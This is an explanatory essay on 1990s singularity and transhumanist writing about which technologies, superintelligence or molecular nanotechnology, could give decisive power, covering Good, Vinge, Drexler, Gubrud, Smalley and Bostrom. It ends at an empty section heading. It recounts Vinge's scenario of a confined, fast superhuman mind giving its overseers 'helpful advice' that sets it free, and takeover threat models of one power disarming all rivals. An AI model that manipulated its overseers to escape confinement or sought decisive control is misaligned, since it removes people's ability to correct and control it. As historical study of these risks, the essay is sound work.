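# Which Technologies Would Give a Superintelligence Decisive Power? The Debate in 1990s Singularity and Transhumanist Writing

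## What was the question, and who was asking it?

In the 1990s a loose group of scientists, economists, programmers and science-fiction writers argued about what would happen if technology produced a mind far more capable than any human one. Many of them expected such a mind within a few decades, but they disagreed about what it could do. Intelligence alone does not build a factory or stop an army, so much of the disagreement was about what would turn it into control over the physical world and over any rival. One answer was that a sufficiently capable mind would find its own means. Another was that a new kind of manufacturing would give decisive power to whoever owned it first. Several writers thought that either technology, the superintelligent mind or the new manufacturing, would quickly lead to the other, and a few doubted that any single invention could settle who controlled the future.

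In this debate, a *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including science and social skill. Most of the writers pictured a computer program, though some thought the first one might begin as a person. *Uploading*, one possible route, means running a copy of a human mind on a computer, possibly much faster than the brain. *Molecular nanotechnology* (hereafter "nanotechnology") is a proposed form of manufacturing that builds objects by precisely controlling where molecules go. Nobody had such a system in the 1990s, but its advocates expected it to produce machines that copy themselves, and so an industrial base that could double repeatedly. The *transition* is the period from the first superintelligence, or the first mature nanotechnology, until a lasting distribution of power is in place.

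### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might take over is older than the argument for how they would do it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject. The writers of the 1990s started from a mechanism proposed by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

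Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpassed all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

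The steps prove less than the word "explosion" suggests. If we accept the definition, the machine can improve on its own design, but how large each improvement is and how long it takes remain open. If every round is harder than the one before, the improvements could slow down. Somebody or something also has to build each new model out of real materials, and the argument doesn't specify who or what that is.

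Good had been more concrete a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then reach the level of a human baby, and for a small further cost that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. The machines would also design low-grade robots, whose "brains" would probably sit in the main machines while the robots took their orders from people. They would offer political and economic advice, which people would heed so long as it was sensible and came out of an impressive-looking box. Good wanted a single machine under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that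 the two machines would hold a summit and decide to join together. His guess for the date was 1978. Some of this is plainly a joke, but it covers physical action, influence over people and what would happen to competing machines, which is more than the famous later paragraph does.

### Vinge's essay and the missing means

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea the name it went by in the 1990s, the Singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He presented the idea in full ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly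 afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

He saw four routes:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
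- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted dates mainly on the steady growth of computing power. He called the networks and the interfaces *intelligence amplification*, or IA. He thought IA was probably an easier route than pure artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human half of the system.

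The case for runaway progress rests on an analogy about speed. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself. Humans can run the tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be about as far ahead of us as we are of animals, and they would create a still more intelligent generation in even less time. Vinge expected the post-human era to begin within a month or two of the first such mind awakening, perhaps within a day or two.

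From this Vinge drew the claim that made the essay famous, that human models of the future will stop working when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress. He called this point the Singularity, and thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into it, as "an opaque wall across the future". Without superhuman minds, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb, which he did not count as a Singularity.

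By 1998 Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This leaves room to analyse the transition, which would begin in a world of ordinary laboratories, power stations and armies. A stronger claim, that nobody can say anything about a world with such minds in it, would rule out asking how they would win control of it.

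In the essay, Vinge says very little about what a superhuman mind would do with those. He comes closest in an argument about escape. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had introduced general readers to nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules and examining their results in safety. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters, and in that time the prisoner could surely devise some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge calls a mind that is human in quality but very fast *weakly* superhuman. A *strongly* superhuman mind would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's. A dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at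 a human insight.

Vinge does not describe what the prisoner does after talking his way out, with what tools, or against whom. He raises human extinction as a possibility but gives no mechanism. He mentions nanotechnology once, in an aside borrowed from Drexler that governments possessing it might decide they no longer needed citizens. Rivals appear only in his argument that nobody can prevent the Singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures someone else gets it first. That is a reason to expect a race, but Vinge does not say what the winner could do to the losers.

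The gap remained five years later. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that anyone who passed through the Singularity would depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge answered that they would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and not much need those left behind. He did not say what that infrastructure would be or how they would build it.

### The Extropians list and the 1998 symposium

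Benford's objection and Vinge's answer come from an event that the economist Robin Hanson organised around the Extropians mailing list. The list was an email forum for people who hoped to use technology to lengthen their lives and enlarge their minds, many of whom had strong libertarian views. It grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988. Discussion on the list was quick, informal and often very good, but it tended to wander off topic.

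In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To keep the discussion focused, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the concept. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and anyone could join an open discussion on the list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

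Besides Benford, Hanson and More, the thirteen commenters included the novelist David Brin, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence who described himself as a cognitive engineer. Drexler was invited, as were Mark Miller, who had written with him on market-based computing, and Gayle Pergamit, who had co-written a popular book on nanotechnology with him. None of the three sent a comment. Neither did Good or the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whose hardware estimates Vinge had relied on. The case for nanotechnology as a source of power therefore had to come from people who were not the field's chief theorists.

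The discussion did not keep to Hanson's plan. Fifteen posts survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In one, dated 11 September, Hanson complains that many people expect big, fast change but few agree on what it is or why they expect it, and that everyone prefers their own concept of the singularity and their own analysis to support it. Another poster, John Clark, had just told him that artificial intelligence was only one path, nanotechnology another and quantum computing perhaps a third, and that one path was enough. Hanson wanted to rule such things out for now. He wrote that he had not answered Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and uploading because Vinge disavowed it. This was unlucky for anyone interested in what would give a superintelligence its power, because the organiser, also one of the sharpest critics present, had set aside the comment that addressed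 that question most directly.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint in a parody of the King James Bible that also summarizes the disagreement fairly. In it, the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". Vinge, the mathematician, sees a breakdown of models, Drexler sees complete control over matter, Hanson sees another economic revolution, and Yudkowsky himself sees intelligence, the source of all power.

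### Hard and soft takeoff

On 16 September, Vinge (1998) sorted the possible futures into his own three categories in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. He also denied that he had written off Bostrom's upload scenario. In the first category, the Singularity does not happen, or nobody can recognise it. The other two are a *hard takeoff*, in which machine intelligence rises very fast from roughly human level to far above it, and a *soft takeoff*, in which the rise is gradual.

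Each could come about in many ways. Artificial intelligence carried a high possibility of a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then turn explosive. He added finely distributed computer systems to the routes of 1993, along with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of human society and its machines as one growing superorganism. Metaman would probably bring a very gentle takeoff. Uploading in its most conservative form would give only weak superhumanity. He then ranked the possibilities, while warning that betting at that stage was really foolish. He put a very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution first. Second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Amplification and Metaman tied for third.

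Nanotechnology is not among the mechanisms, which fits Vinge's view that only superhuman minds make a Singularity. Whether the takeoff is hard or soft matters a great deal for how a superintelligence could gain power. In a soft takeoff, it has years to earn money, hire people and order equipment, but its competitors have the same years to catch up. In a hard takeoff, it is far ahead of everyone within days or weeks but starts with whatever machinery already exists. To turn that lead into control, it would need some way to change the physical world nearly as fast as it thinks. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge called a soft takeoff "ever so much safer" and hoped for one. He considered a hard takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly possibilities.

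Hanson read the message of 16 September as abandoning the original claim. He wrote back the same day that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge would not elaborate or defend his dramatic opinions about timing and speed. This is a little harsh, because Vinge had supported his expectation of speed with an analogy to natural selection and human thought, though he had given no reason for the ranking. Hanson added that Drexler had also voiced dramatic opinions about the pace of nanotechnology in private and, as far as he knew, had not defended them in public.

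The whole debate consists of essays and informal posts, some written in one pass, with no experiments and few calculations. Vinge warned that his scenarios were not consistent with one another. At the end of Hanson's selection, Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, announced that he had found out what would really happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. These texts are good evidence of what people believed and of which conclusions depend on which premises, but they carry little weight as forecasts.

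The nearest thing to a calculation in the selection shows the difficulty. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

after which, on paper, computing power is infinite. Hanson took this from an essay of Yudkowsky's as the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, and doubted its premise, since nobody would expect twice as many hardware researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and never as a technical argument.

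He gave his own estimate in the same post, in the thread by Finney and colleagues. Given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, with the Singularity following between an hour and a year later. He offered the first figure on his own authority, but based the second on what he called an amateur's grasp of "fast infrastructures", and relied on Drexler for the claim that these exist.

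## Why was nanotechnology expected to give decisive power on its own?

The fast infrastructure in Yudkowsky's estimate came from Drexler, who had proposed it for a world still run by ordinary people. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that self-copying molecular machines could make almost anything, including weapons, and that their owners would have an industry that grew in hours. His argument does not require superhuman intelligence.

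### How an assembler would work

Ordinary factories handle atoms in bulk. Even a transistor of the mid-1980s held trillions of them. Drexler proposed to bond molecules to a product a few at a time, each at a chosen place, and he cited the living cell as evidence that machines can do this. Ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, link amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. A ribosome is thus a programmable machine that builds complex molecules, although it can use only amino acids and can add them only to the end of a chain.

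An *assembler* would have neither restriction. Drexler described a device of about a million atoms, consisting of a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a mechanism reads the bumps on a molecular tape and moves the arm accordingly. Conveyors supply energy and small reactive molecules. The arm presses the molecules one at a time against the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds them in place. The product could be diamond, metal or ceramic, not just protein.

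Nobody could build an assembler directly in 1986, so Drexler proposed to get there in stages. Biochemists would learn to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, protein machines would build tougher machines, and those would lead to assemblers. He expected the results to sweep the world within ten to fifty years. He also thought engineers would practice what he called *design-ahead*, using computer models of molecules to plan products, including weapons, before assemblers existed. They could finish the designs in advance, so years of quiet work might turn into hardware very suddenly once assemblers arrived.

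Drexler answered the obvious physical objections with the same evidence from biology. Heat makes molecules vibrate, but some cells copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because their machinery proofreads the copy. Radiation breaks molecules, but cells repair or replace them. He argued that evolution would not have produced assemblers even if they are possible, because it proceeds by small changes, and a living thing can't shut down while it replaces its whole system of manufacture. These replies make a good case that molecular machines can work, but they are weaker evidence for machines that build in diamond, since, as he noted himself, no cell makes diamond fibre.

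### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler estimated the copying time from the size of the machine and the speed of its arm. Small things can move quickly: an insect's wing is about a thousand times shorter than a human arm and beats about a thousand times as often. An assembler's arm would be some fifty million times shorter than ours, and fast enzymes already process almost a million molecules per second, so he assumed that the arm could place a million atoms per second. A complete *replicator*, a machine able to copy itself, would also need tape readers, chemical processors, more arms and a simple computer. He put the total at less than 150 million atoms, rounded it up to a billion to be safe, and ignored the help of the extra arms:

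$$\frac{10^9 \text{ atoms}}{10^6 \text{ atoms per second}} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

That is just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions.

If the first machine did all the work, it would make 36 copies in ten hours, which is 36,000 seconds. But each copy makes copies too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are

$$2^{36} = 68{,}719{,}476{,}736$$

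of them, which agrees with Drexler's "over 68 billion". At that stage the number sounds more impressive than it is. If the machines are mostly carbon, all 68.7 billion together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Some eight hours later, after about 65 doublings, they would weigh a ton. After about 138 doublings, or 38 hours from the start, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler gives less than a day and less than two days for these points, and adds that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before.

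The result does not depend much on the exact copying time. Even if each doubling took 28 hours, a hundred times longer than Drexler estimated, the machines would reach a ton in about eleven weeks. Bacteria already double about as fast as his original estimate. The difference is that the replicators' owners could stop the copying and change the instructions, after which a ton of replicators could make a ton of something else in roughly the time they would need to copy themselves.

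Drexler's example is a rocket engine that grows in a vat. The operator floods the vat with a fluid of assemblers, which link up around a "seed", a tiny computer that holds the plans. Pumps then replace the fluid with dissolved aluminium compounds, oxygen-rich compounds and fuel. The assemblers lay down diamond fibre where the engine must be strong and sapphire where it must resist heat. The job takes less than a day and needs almost no human attention, and the engine weighs over 90 percent less than a metal one.

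The doubling calculation assumes unlimited supplies. Once the replicators weigh a ton, they need another ton of raw material, and a matching amount of energy, to double again in the next 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). Ten doublings later, they need about a thousand tons in the same time. Eventually, pumping, mining and sunlight limit how fast they can grow. Drexler expected other molecular machines, *disassemblers*, to break down rock for raw material, and assembler-built solar collectors to supply the energy. That relaxes the limit, but the collectors still need land and the disassemblers still need a supply of rock.

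Heat is another limit, and Drexler himself worked through an example. A flat sheet of assembler arms running at his standard rate would take over a year to build a slab one metre thick. Faster arms might do it in a day, but the heat from each square metre could cook hundreds of steaks and might damage the machinery. He proposed making small blocks elsewhere and having larger machines stack them.

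Errors matter even more, because a faulty copy may be unable to copy itself. If the chance of a mistake at each atom is $\varepsilon$, the chance of a perfect copy of a billion-atom machine is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{10^9} \approx e^{-10^9\varepsilon}.$$

If replicators matched the best error rate that Drexler cites for DNA copying, one in 100 billion, about 99 copies in 100 would be perfect. At one error in 100 million, only about one copy in 22,000 would be perfect, and if every mistake were fatal, the population would hardly grow. Many mistakes would be harmless, and Drexler planned for proofreading and spare parts. Still, explosive growth depends on very accurate copying, and Drexler could apply the accuracy figures from biology to replicators only by analogy.

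Drexler supplied more of the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. His proposal had become less like a swarm of artificial bacteria and more like a factory. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces a later exchange of letters in which Drexler summarised it. The book describes the physical basis for desktop *nanofactories*, which contain no roaming replicators. Instead, computers, conveyors and positioning devices of different sizes join small parts into larger ones. The arguments from doubling and speed still apply. A nanofactory could build another nanofactory, and if its moving parts are a million times smaller, they can work a million times as fast, so each kilogram of factory produces a million times as much.

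### From production to power

Drexler wrote in his eleventh chapter that states would no doubt play a dominant role in developing replicators, and could use them to produce vast quantities of weapons. The simplest course would be to copy existing designs. A government that could grow tanks or missiles in vats would no longer need a large workforce or a long mobilisation, and would largely escape the usual limits on the size of its arsenal. Mass-producing weapons is the use of the technology that follows most directly from the doubling calculation.

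Drexler also expected better weapons. Stronger, lighter materials would improve existing designs, and design-ahead might add novelties such as programmable germs. He thought it mattered more that nanomachines and advanced AI could help a state seize and govern territory, whereas nuclear weapons can only destroy. Police could use surveillance devices too small to see and drugs that act on a whole population. A government with replicators would also not need most people's labour, and Drexler feared that a totalitarian one might kill them. Vinge's aside about governments that no longer need citizens comes from this passage. If Drexler was right, conquerors would no longer be held back by the difficulty of controlling a country afterwards or by their need for its people's work.

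Replicators released to destroy would give a more doubtful kind of power, because their owner could threaten everyone with them but could not use them to rule, and might not survive their release. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that could crowd out real vegetation even if their leaves were no better than the solar cells of the time, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could reduce the living world to dust in days. This scenario became known as *gray goo*. A nuclear war requires a large amount of exotic hardware, but a single speck made of common elements might be enough to start this kind of destruction.

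Later work made gray goo look even less useful. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what a single gray goo machine would have to do: travel, keep out ultraviolet light and hostile chemicals, carry its own blueprints and computer, digest whatever it finds, and build copies of itself from the result. The Center saw essentially no military value in such a machine, though it might serve for blackmail. Freitas also quotes Drexler himself, who wrote with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that highly productive nanofactories need no free-living replicators, and that ordinary military competition was the greater problem. So the case for decisive power depends on the weapons that people would make with the factories, and is only slightly weaker if nobody ever builds a replicator that can live in the wild.

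Drexler called whoever took the lead in developing assemblers the *leading force*, and presumed that some government or group of governments would control it. He thought it likely to gain "a temporary but overwhelming military advantage" before any rival had assemblers. If the outcome of an arms race looked doubtful, he thought the leading force would probably use that advantage to stop anyone from catching up. He opposed campaigns to ban the research in one country for the same reason. He argued that a democracy that gave up nanotechnology unilaterally would be disarming itself, and that neither pacifists nor guerrillas could resist an aggressor that had it.

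Drexler wanted the leading force to be democratic and cautious. It would hand out *limited assemblers*, which make only approved products, and sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. It might also destroy the records of how it built the first assemblers. He regarded these measures as delaying tactics, to allow time to develop defensive nanomachines, which he called active shields. He expected dangerous replicators to be much simpler to design than a defence against them, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so he saw no way to avoid a period of danger.

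### Gubrud's arms race

The weak point in this account is its assumption that one power would have a lead. Drexler himself said that an open-ended race between powers with replicating assemblers would be hard to predict. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, examined such a race in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper he wrote for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded.

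Suppose that two hostile states have the same technology and one begins to build up its forces first. Gubrud reckoned that the other falls behind by roughly a factor of two for each generation of copying it misses. If each generation takes fifteen minutes, a state that starts an hour late faces odds of 16 to 1, and one that starts two and a half hours late faces odds of about 1,000 to 1. He thought an advantage of even a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. But the race slows down when each side begins to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours, and the late starter can then close much of the gap. Each government therefore has a strong reason to start first and to strike before its advantage is gone.

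Strategists call an arms race unstable if a state can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis unstable if it can gain one by moving first. Gubrud expected both kinds of instability. In the oceans and in orbit, opposing swarms of small machines would mingle so closely that an attack could arrive almost immediately. Whoever attacked everywhere at once would destroy much of the other side before it could respond. He dismissed more exotic weapons, such as a germ that kills people with certain genes. He wrote that such a germ would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose war machine doesn't depend on people.

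He agreed with Drexler that a big enough lead would be decisive. A state far ahead might disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties. It could dig deep shelters for its whole population in days, build interceptors in almost any number, and send sabotage devices the size of tiny insects to disable its rivals' missiles. But he didn't believe anyone would get that far ahead, because researchers in many countries were already working on the early steps. Once an assembler seemed about five years' work away, governments would notice and start to race, and a project years ahead of the others would cost far more than one that finished slightly later. Nuclear weapons would also continue to deter attack. A threatened state could build more of them, and radiation might be especially harmful to nanomachines. He also doubted that elected leaders would make an unprovoked attack on a large country,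 even a disarmed one.

Drexler and Gubrud therefore disagreed on a fairly narrow point. Drexler expected a breakthrough, with designs already finished when it came, while Gubrud expected several countries to reach the technology at about the same time. Neither had evidence to settle this, because nobody had built anything from which to measure the pace of progress. Gubrud concluded that fear of a rival's decisive lead would be enough to start a ruinous arms race, whether or not such a lead was possible, and that states would eventually need a single international security system. He added that AI might cause much the same trouble without assemblers, because a fully automated industry can in principle reproduce itself, though conventional machinery would take much longer to do it.

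### Smalley's objections

All of this assumes that somebody can build an assembler. The best-known critic of that assumption was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He did not oppose nanotechnology in general, and said that *Engines of Creation* had started him on his own work in the field. But in *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold several atoms at once. Its fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

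In a 2003 open letter, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need them. Assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together, and bonds between neighbouring atoms would hold each molecule together.

Smalley took the comparison with enzymes literally. In the letters in Baum, he agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, then asked where it would come from and what liquid it would work in. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and anything that works in water can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most other materials that modern industry depends on. He asked Drexler, if he had an equally precise chemistry that worked without water, to explain it.

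Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as solvents and random motion do in a flask. Because the machine would control which molecules met, and at what angle, it would prevent most unwanted reactions. Citing the analysis in *Nanosystems*, he claimed that with well-chosen molecules it could carry out about a million steps per second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley replied that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way one wants. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

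The objection about fingers fails against what Drexler proposed. The objection about water is open to doubt, and the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said that no scientist had yet been willing to endorse it. The length of Smalley's list is a much better question. An assembler that could perform only a few reactions might still make something valuable, but it could make only a limited range of things, and it might be unable to make all its own parts. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on long experience of how molecules behave, but neither cited an experiment that settled the point. Smalley was also wrong to treat Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work.

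### What exists now

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) partly provided one. Its committee had to judge whether manufacturing could use molecular self-assembly, in which molecules drift about and settle into stable arrangements on their own. The committee found this feasible for materials and devices, and noted that industry already used it for membranes and simple medical sensors. But simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the share of products that work falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. Complex products would need something more like Drexler's controlled machinery.

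The National Research Council committee noted that one protein complex in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment, which counts against the strong form of Smalley's claim. It also described experiments in which researchers used a very sharp probe to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and, in 2004, placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at this scale, but it saw "a vast gulf" between such slow, difficult experiments and mass production. If the smallest features that chip factories could make kept halving in size every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about forty years, in the mid-2040s. To make large objects cheaply by Drexler's route, the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. The committee acknowledged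 technical arguments that the machines could eventually achieve this, but it had no working system on which to test those arguments.

Protein design has advanced the furthest of the stages that Drexler laid out in 1986. Biochemists at that time could not predict how a long protein chain would fold, and had designed only short chains of a few dozen amino acids. Researchers now design many new proteins on computers and make them in the laboratory. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures. This is progress along the route Drexler proposed, but the products are still proteins, which are soft and work only in a narrow range of conditions, and he hoped to move beyond those limits.

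As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, or a nanofactory that can build another. Drexler's range ends in 2036. Until someone builds such a machine, his figure of 1,000 seconds remains a design estimate, and every estimate of military advantage that depends on it remains theoretical.

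## Why were superintelligence and nanotechnology treated as a pair?

Drexler expected AI to be doing some of the engineering by the time assemblers arrived. In the chapter on artificial intelligence in *Engines of Creation*, he argued that the two technologies would speed each other up. AI would design molecular machines, and molecular machines would build faster computers for the AI. Twelve years later, Nick Bostrom claimed more generally that whichever of the two came first would soon bring the other. If he was right, it matters less which one gives decisive power, because the owner of either would soon have both.

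### Drexler's loop

Drexler's argument started with automated design. His example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had invented electronic devices and evolved fleets that won a science-fiction war game tournament. Drexler expected engineers to work with successors of such programs, at first sketching designs for the software to refine, and later just stating goals and choosing among its proposals. Eventually the programs would design molecular machines and test them in simulation. That would bring the first assembler sooner and leave more finished designs ready for it to build, so the jump in technology afterwards would be larger.

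Assemblers would in turn make the machines think faster. Drexler compared the parts of a brain with mid-1980s electronics. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. Drexler used the lower ratio and concluded that a brainlike electronic device would think about a million times as fast as a brain. If assemblers built the device, it might fit in a cubic centimetre, and the shorter wiring could raise the factor to ten million, but he returned to one million to be conservative about cooling.

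The result would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that draws fifteen megawatts and needs three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds, it would do as much work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. At a millionfold speed, ten seconds is ten million seconds of thought, and the engineer works about 10.5 million seconds a year. In an hour, the block would do roughly 350 years of design work.

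Drexler expected this loop to quickly bring many fields of technology to the limits set by natural law, where progress would stop. He also separated technical AI, which designs things, from social AI, which understands people. He called a system with both abilities, in charge of energy, materials and assemblers, a "genie machine". But technical AI alone could upset the military balance by giving one side a sudden, massive lead, so his version of the pair does not require a machine that has goals of its own or can hold a conversation.

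### Bostrom's four cases

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Bostrom named superintelligence and mature nanotechnology as the two most important potential technologies. He considered it an open question which would come first, and he asked what would happen if the world had only one of them.

| | With superintelligence | Without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| With nanotechnology | The most radical changes become possible, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer in a few days | Very fast progress by present standards, but no singularity, because complex products remain hard to design |
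| Without nanotechnology | Perhaps a singularity, but without the most radical physical changes | Ordinary progress, until one of the two arrives |

Bostrom did not discuss the case with neither technology, so the last entry is an inference from the other three.

He thought that with nanotechnology alone, several years would pass before most things were made by the new methods, because someone would first have to design them. In his reply, Vinge agreed that this would not be a singularity, but he was more pessimistic. He expected tools and design problems to become so complex that overall progress would level off.

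Whether superintelligence alone would change the world quickly depends on what counts as a change. Bostrom thought important features of the world might become radically different in a very short time, especially if those features include experience and thought. That is a reasonable definition of a singularity, but we learn little about power from it, because data centres could fill with brilliant new minds while the world's armies and factories stayed the same. Max More thought physical changes would take time unless nanotechnology and robotics came first.

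If either technology soon leads to the other, the two mixed cases, in which only one exists, are just stages on the way to having both, and the question is how long each would last. Bostrom expected design problems to delay nanotechnology for years, yet he also expected nanotechnology to deliver better-than-brain computers easily. These expectations are consistent if computers are unusually easy to design. They may be, since a computer consists largely of a few small parts repeated many times, while a surgical instrument that has to work inside a living body is much harder to design.

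### From superintelligence to nanotechnology

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence should, it seems, be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, but he offered almost no argument for this. Drexler had given a better reason in 1986, when he considered how much the need for experiments would slow down an AI engineer.

He argued that engineers run so many experiments because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody can predict how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because that depends on tiny cracks and on how exactly the metal was processed. An assembler would make every part to an exact specification, so a designer could calculate how it would behave. AI systems would still experiment where that was quicker or cheaper than calculation, or where basic knowledge was missing. In those cases, assemblers could build microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments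 at once.

This argument is good for the second assembler but much weaker for the first. Assemblers would make the experiments quick, but until the AI has built one, it must use the same laboratories as everybody else and work at the same speed.

A superintelligence could try to replace most experiments with simulations. Vinge expected runaway progress because such minds could run simulations much faster than people can, but this works only as far as the simulations are accurate. The basic physics of molecules is well understood, but the computation needed for an exact calculation grows roughly exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, which they check against experiments for new kinds of reactions. A superintelligence might well find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better.

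The history of protein folding gives some evidence for both sides. In 1986, when nobody could predict the fold of a long natural chain, Drexler wrote that the number of plausible folds was astronomical, and he advised engineers to design proteins that fold predictably instead. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It did so without simulating how the chain moves as it folds, so a cleverer method succeeded on a problem that had seemed to require an impossible amount of calculation. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. There is no comparable record of machines pressing reactive molecules onto a diamond surface, because hardly anyone has tried it.

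Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, wrote that if physics allows strong nanotechnology, the only remaining problem is bootstrapping, because the first nanomachines are hard to build without nanomechanical tools. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, described two ways to start, which might be combined: engineering proteins, as Drexler proposed, and using an atomic-force microscope to place single atoms on a surface. He called the problem very hard and did not expect an assembler within a couple of years, but thought one might be built in the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

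In a later paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom called input and output the trivial part of building an AI, because cameras, speakers and robot arms already exist. These devices are enough for a machine that has to learn and talk, but they don't let it position individual molecules.

Suppose that human researchers would need twenty years to build an assembler, fifteen of them for thinking and five for waiting while cells grow, samples arrive and instruments finish their runs. A mind a million times faster would finish the fifteen years of thinking in about eight minutes, but it would still have to wait for the experiments. It could plan fewer and better experiments and run more of them side by side, which might cut the five years to one, or to a few months. Thinking even faster would not shorten the wait further. On these numbers, Bostrom is right that superintelligence would lead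 to nanotechnology fairly soon. To build an assembler within days, the mind would have to get the design right with almost no experiments, and neither Bostrom nor Drexler gave a reason to expect that.

### From nanotechnology to superintelligence

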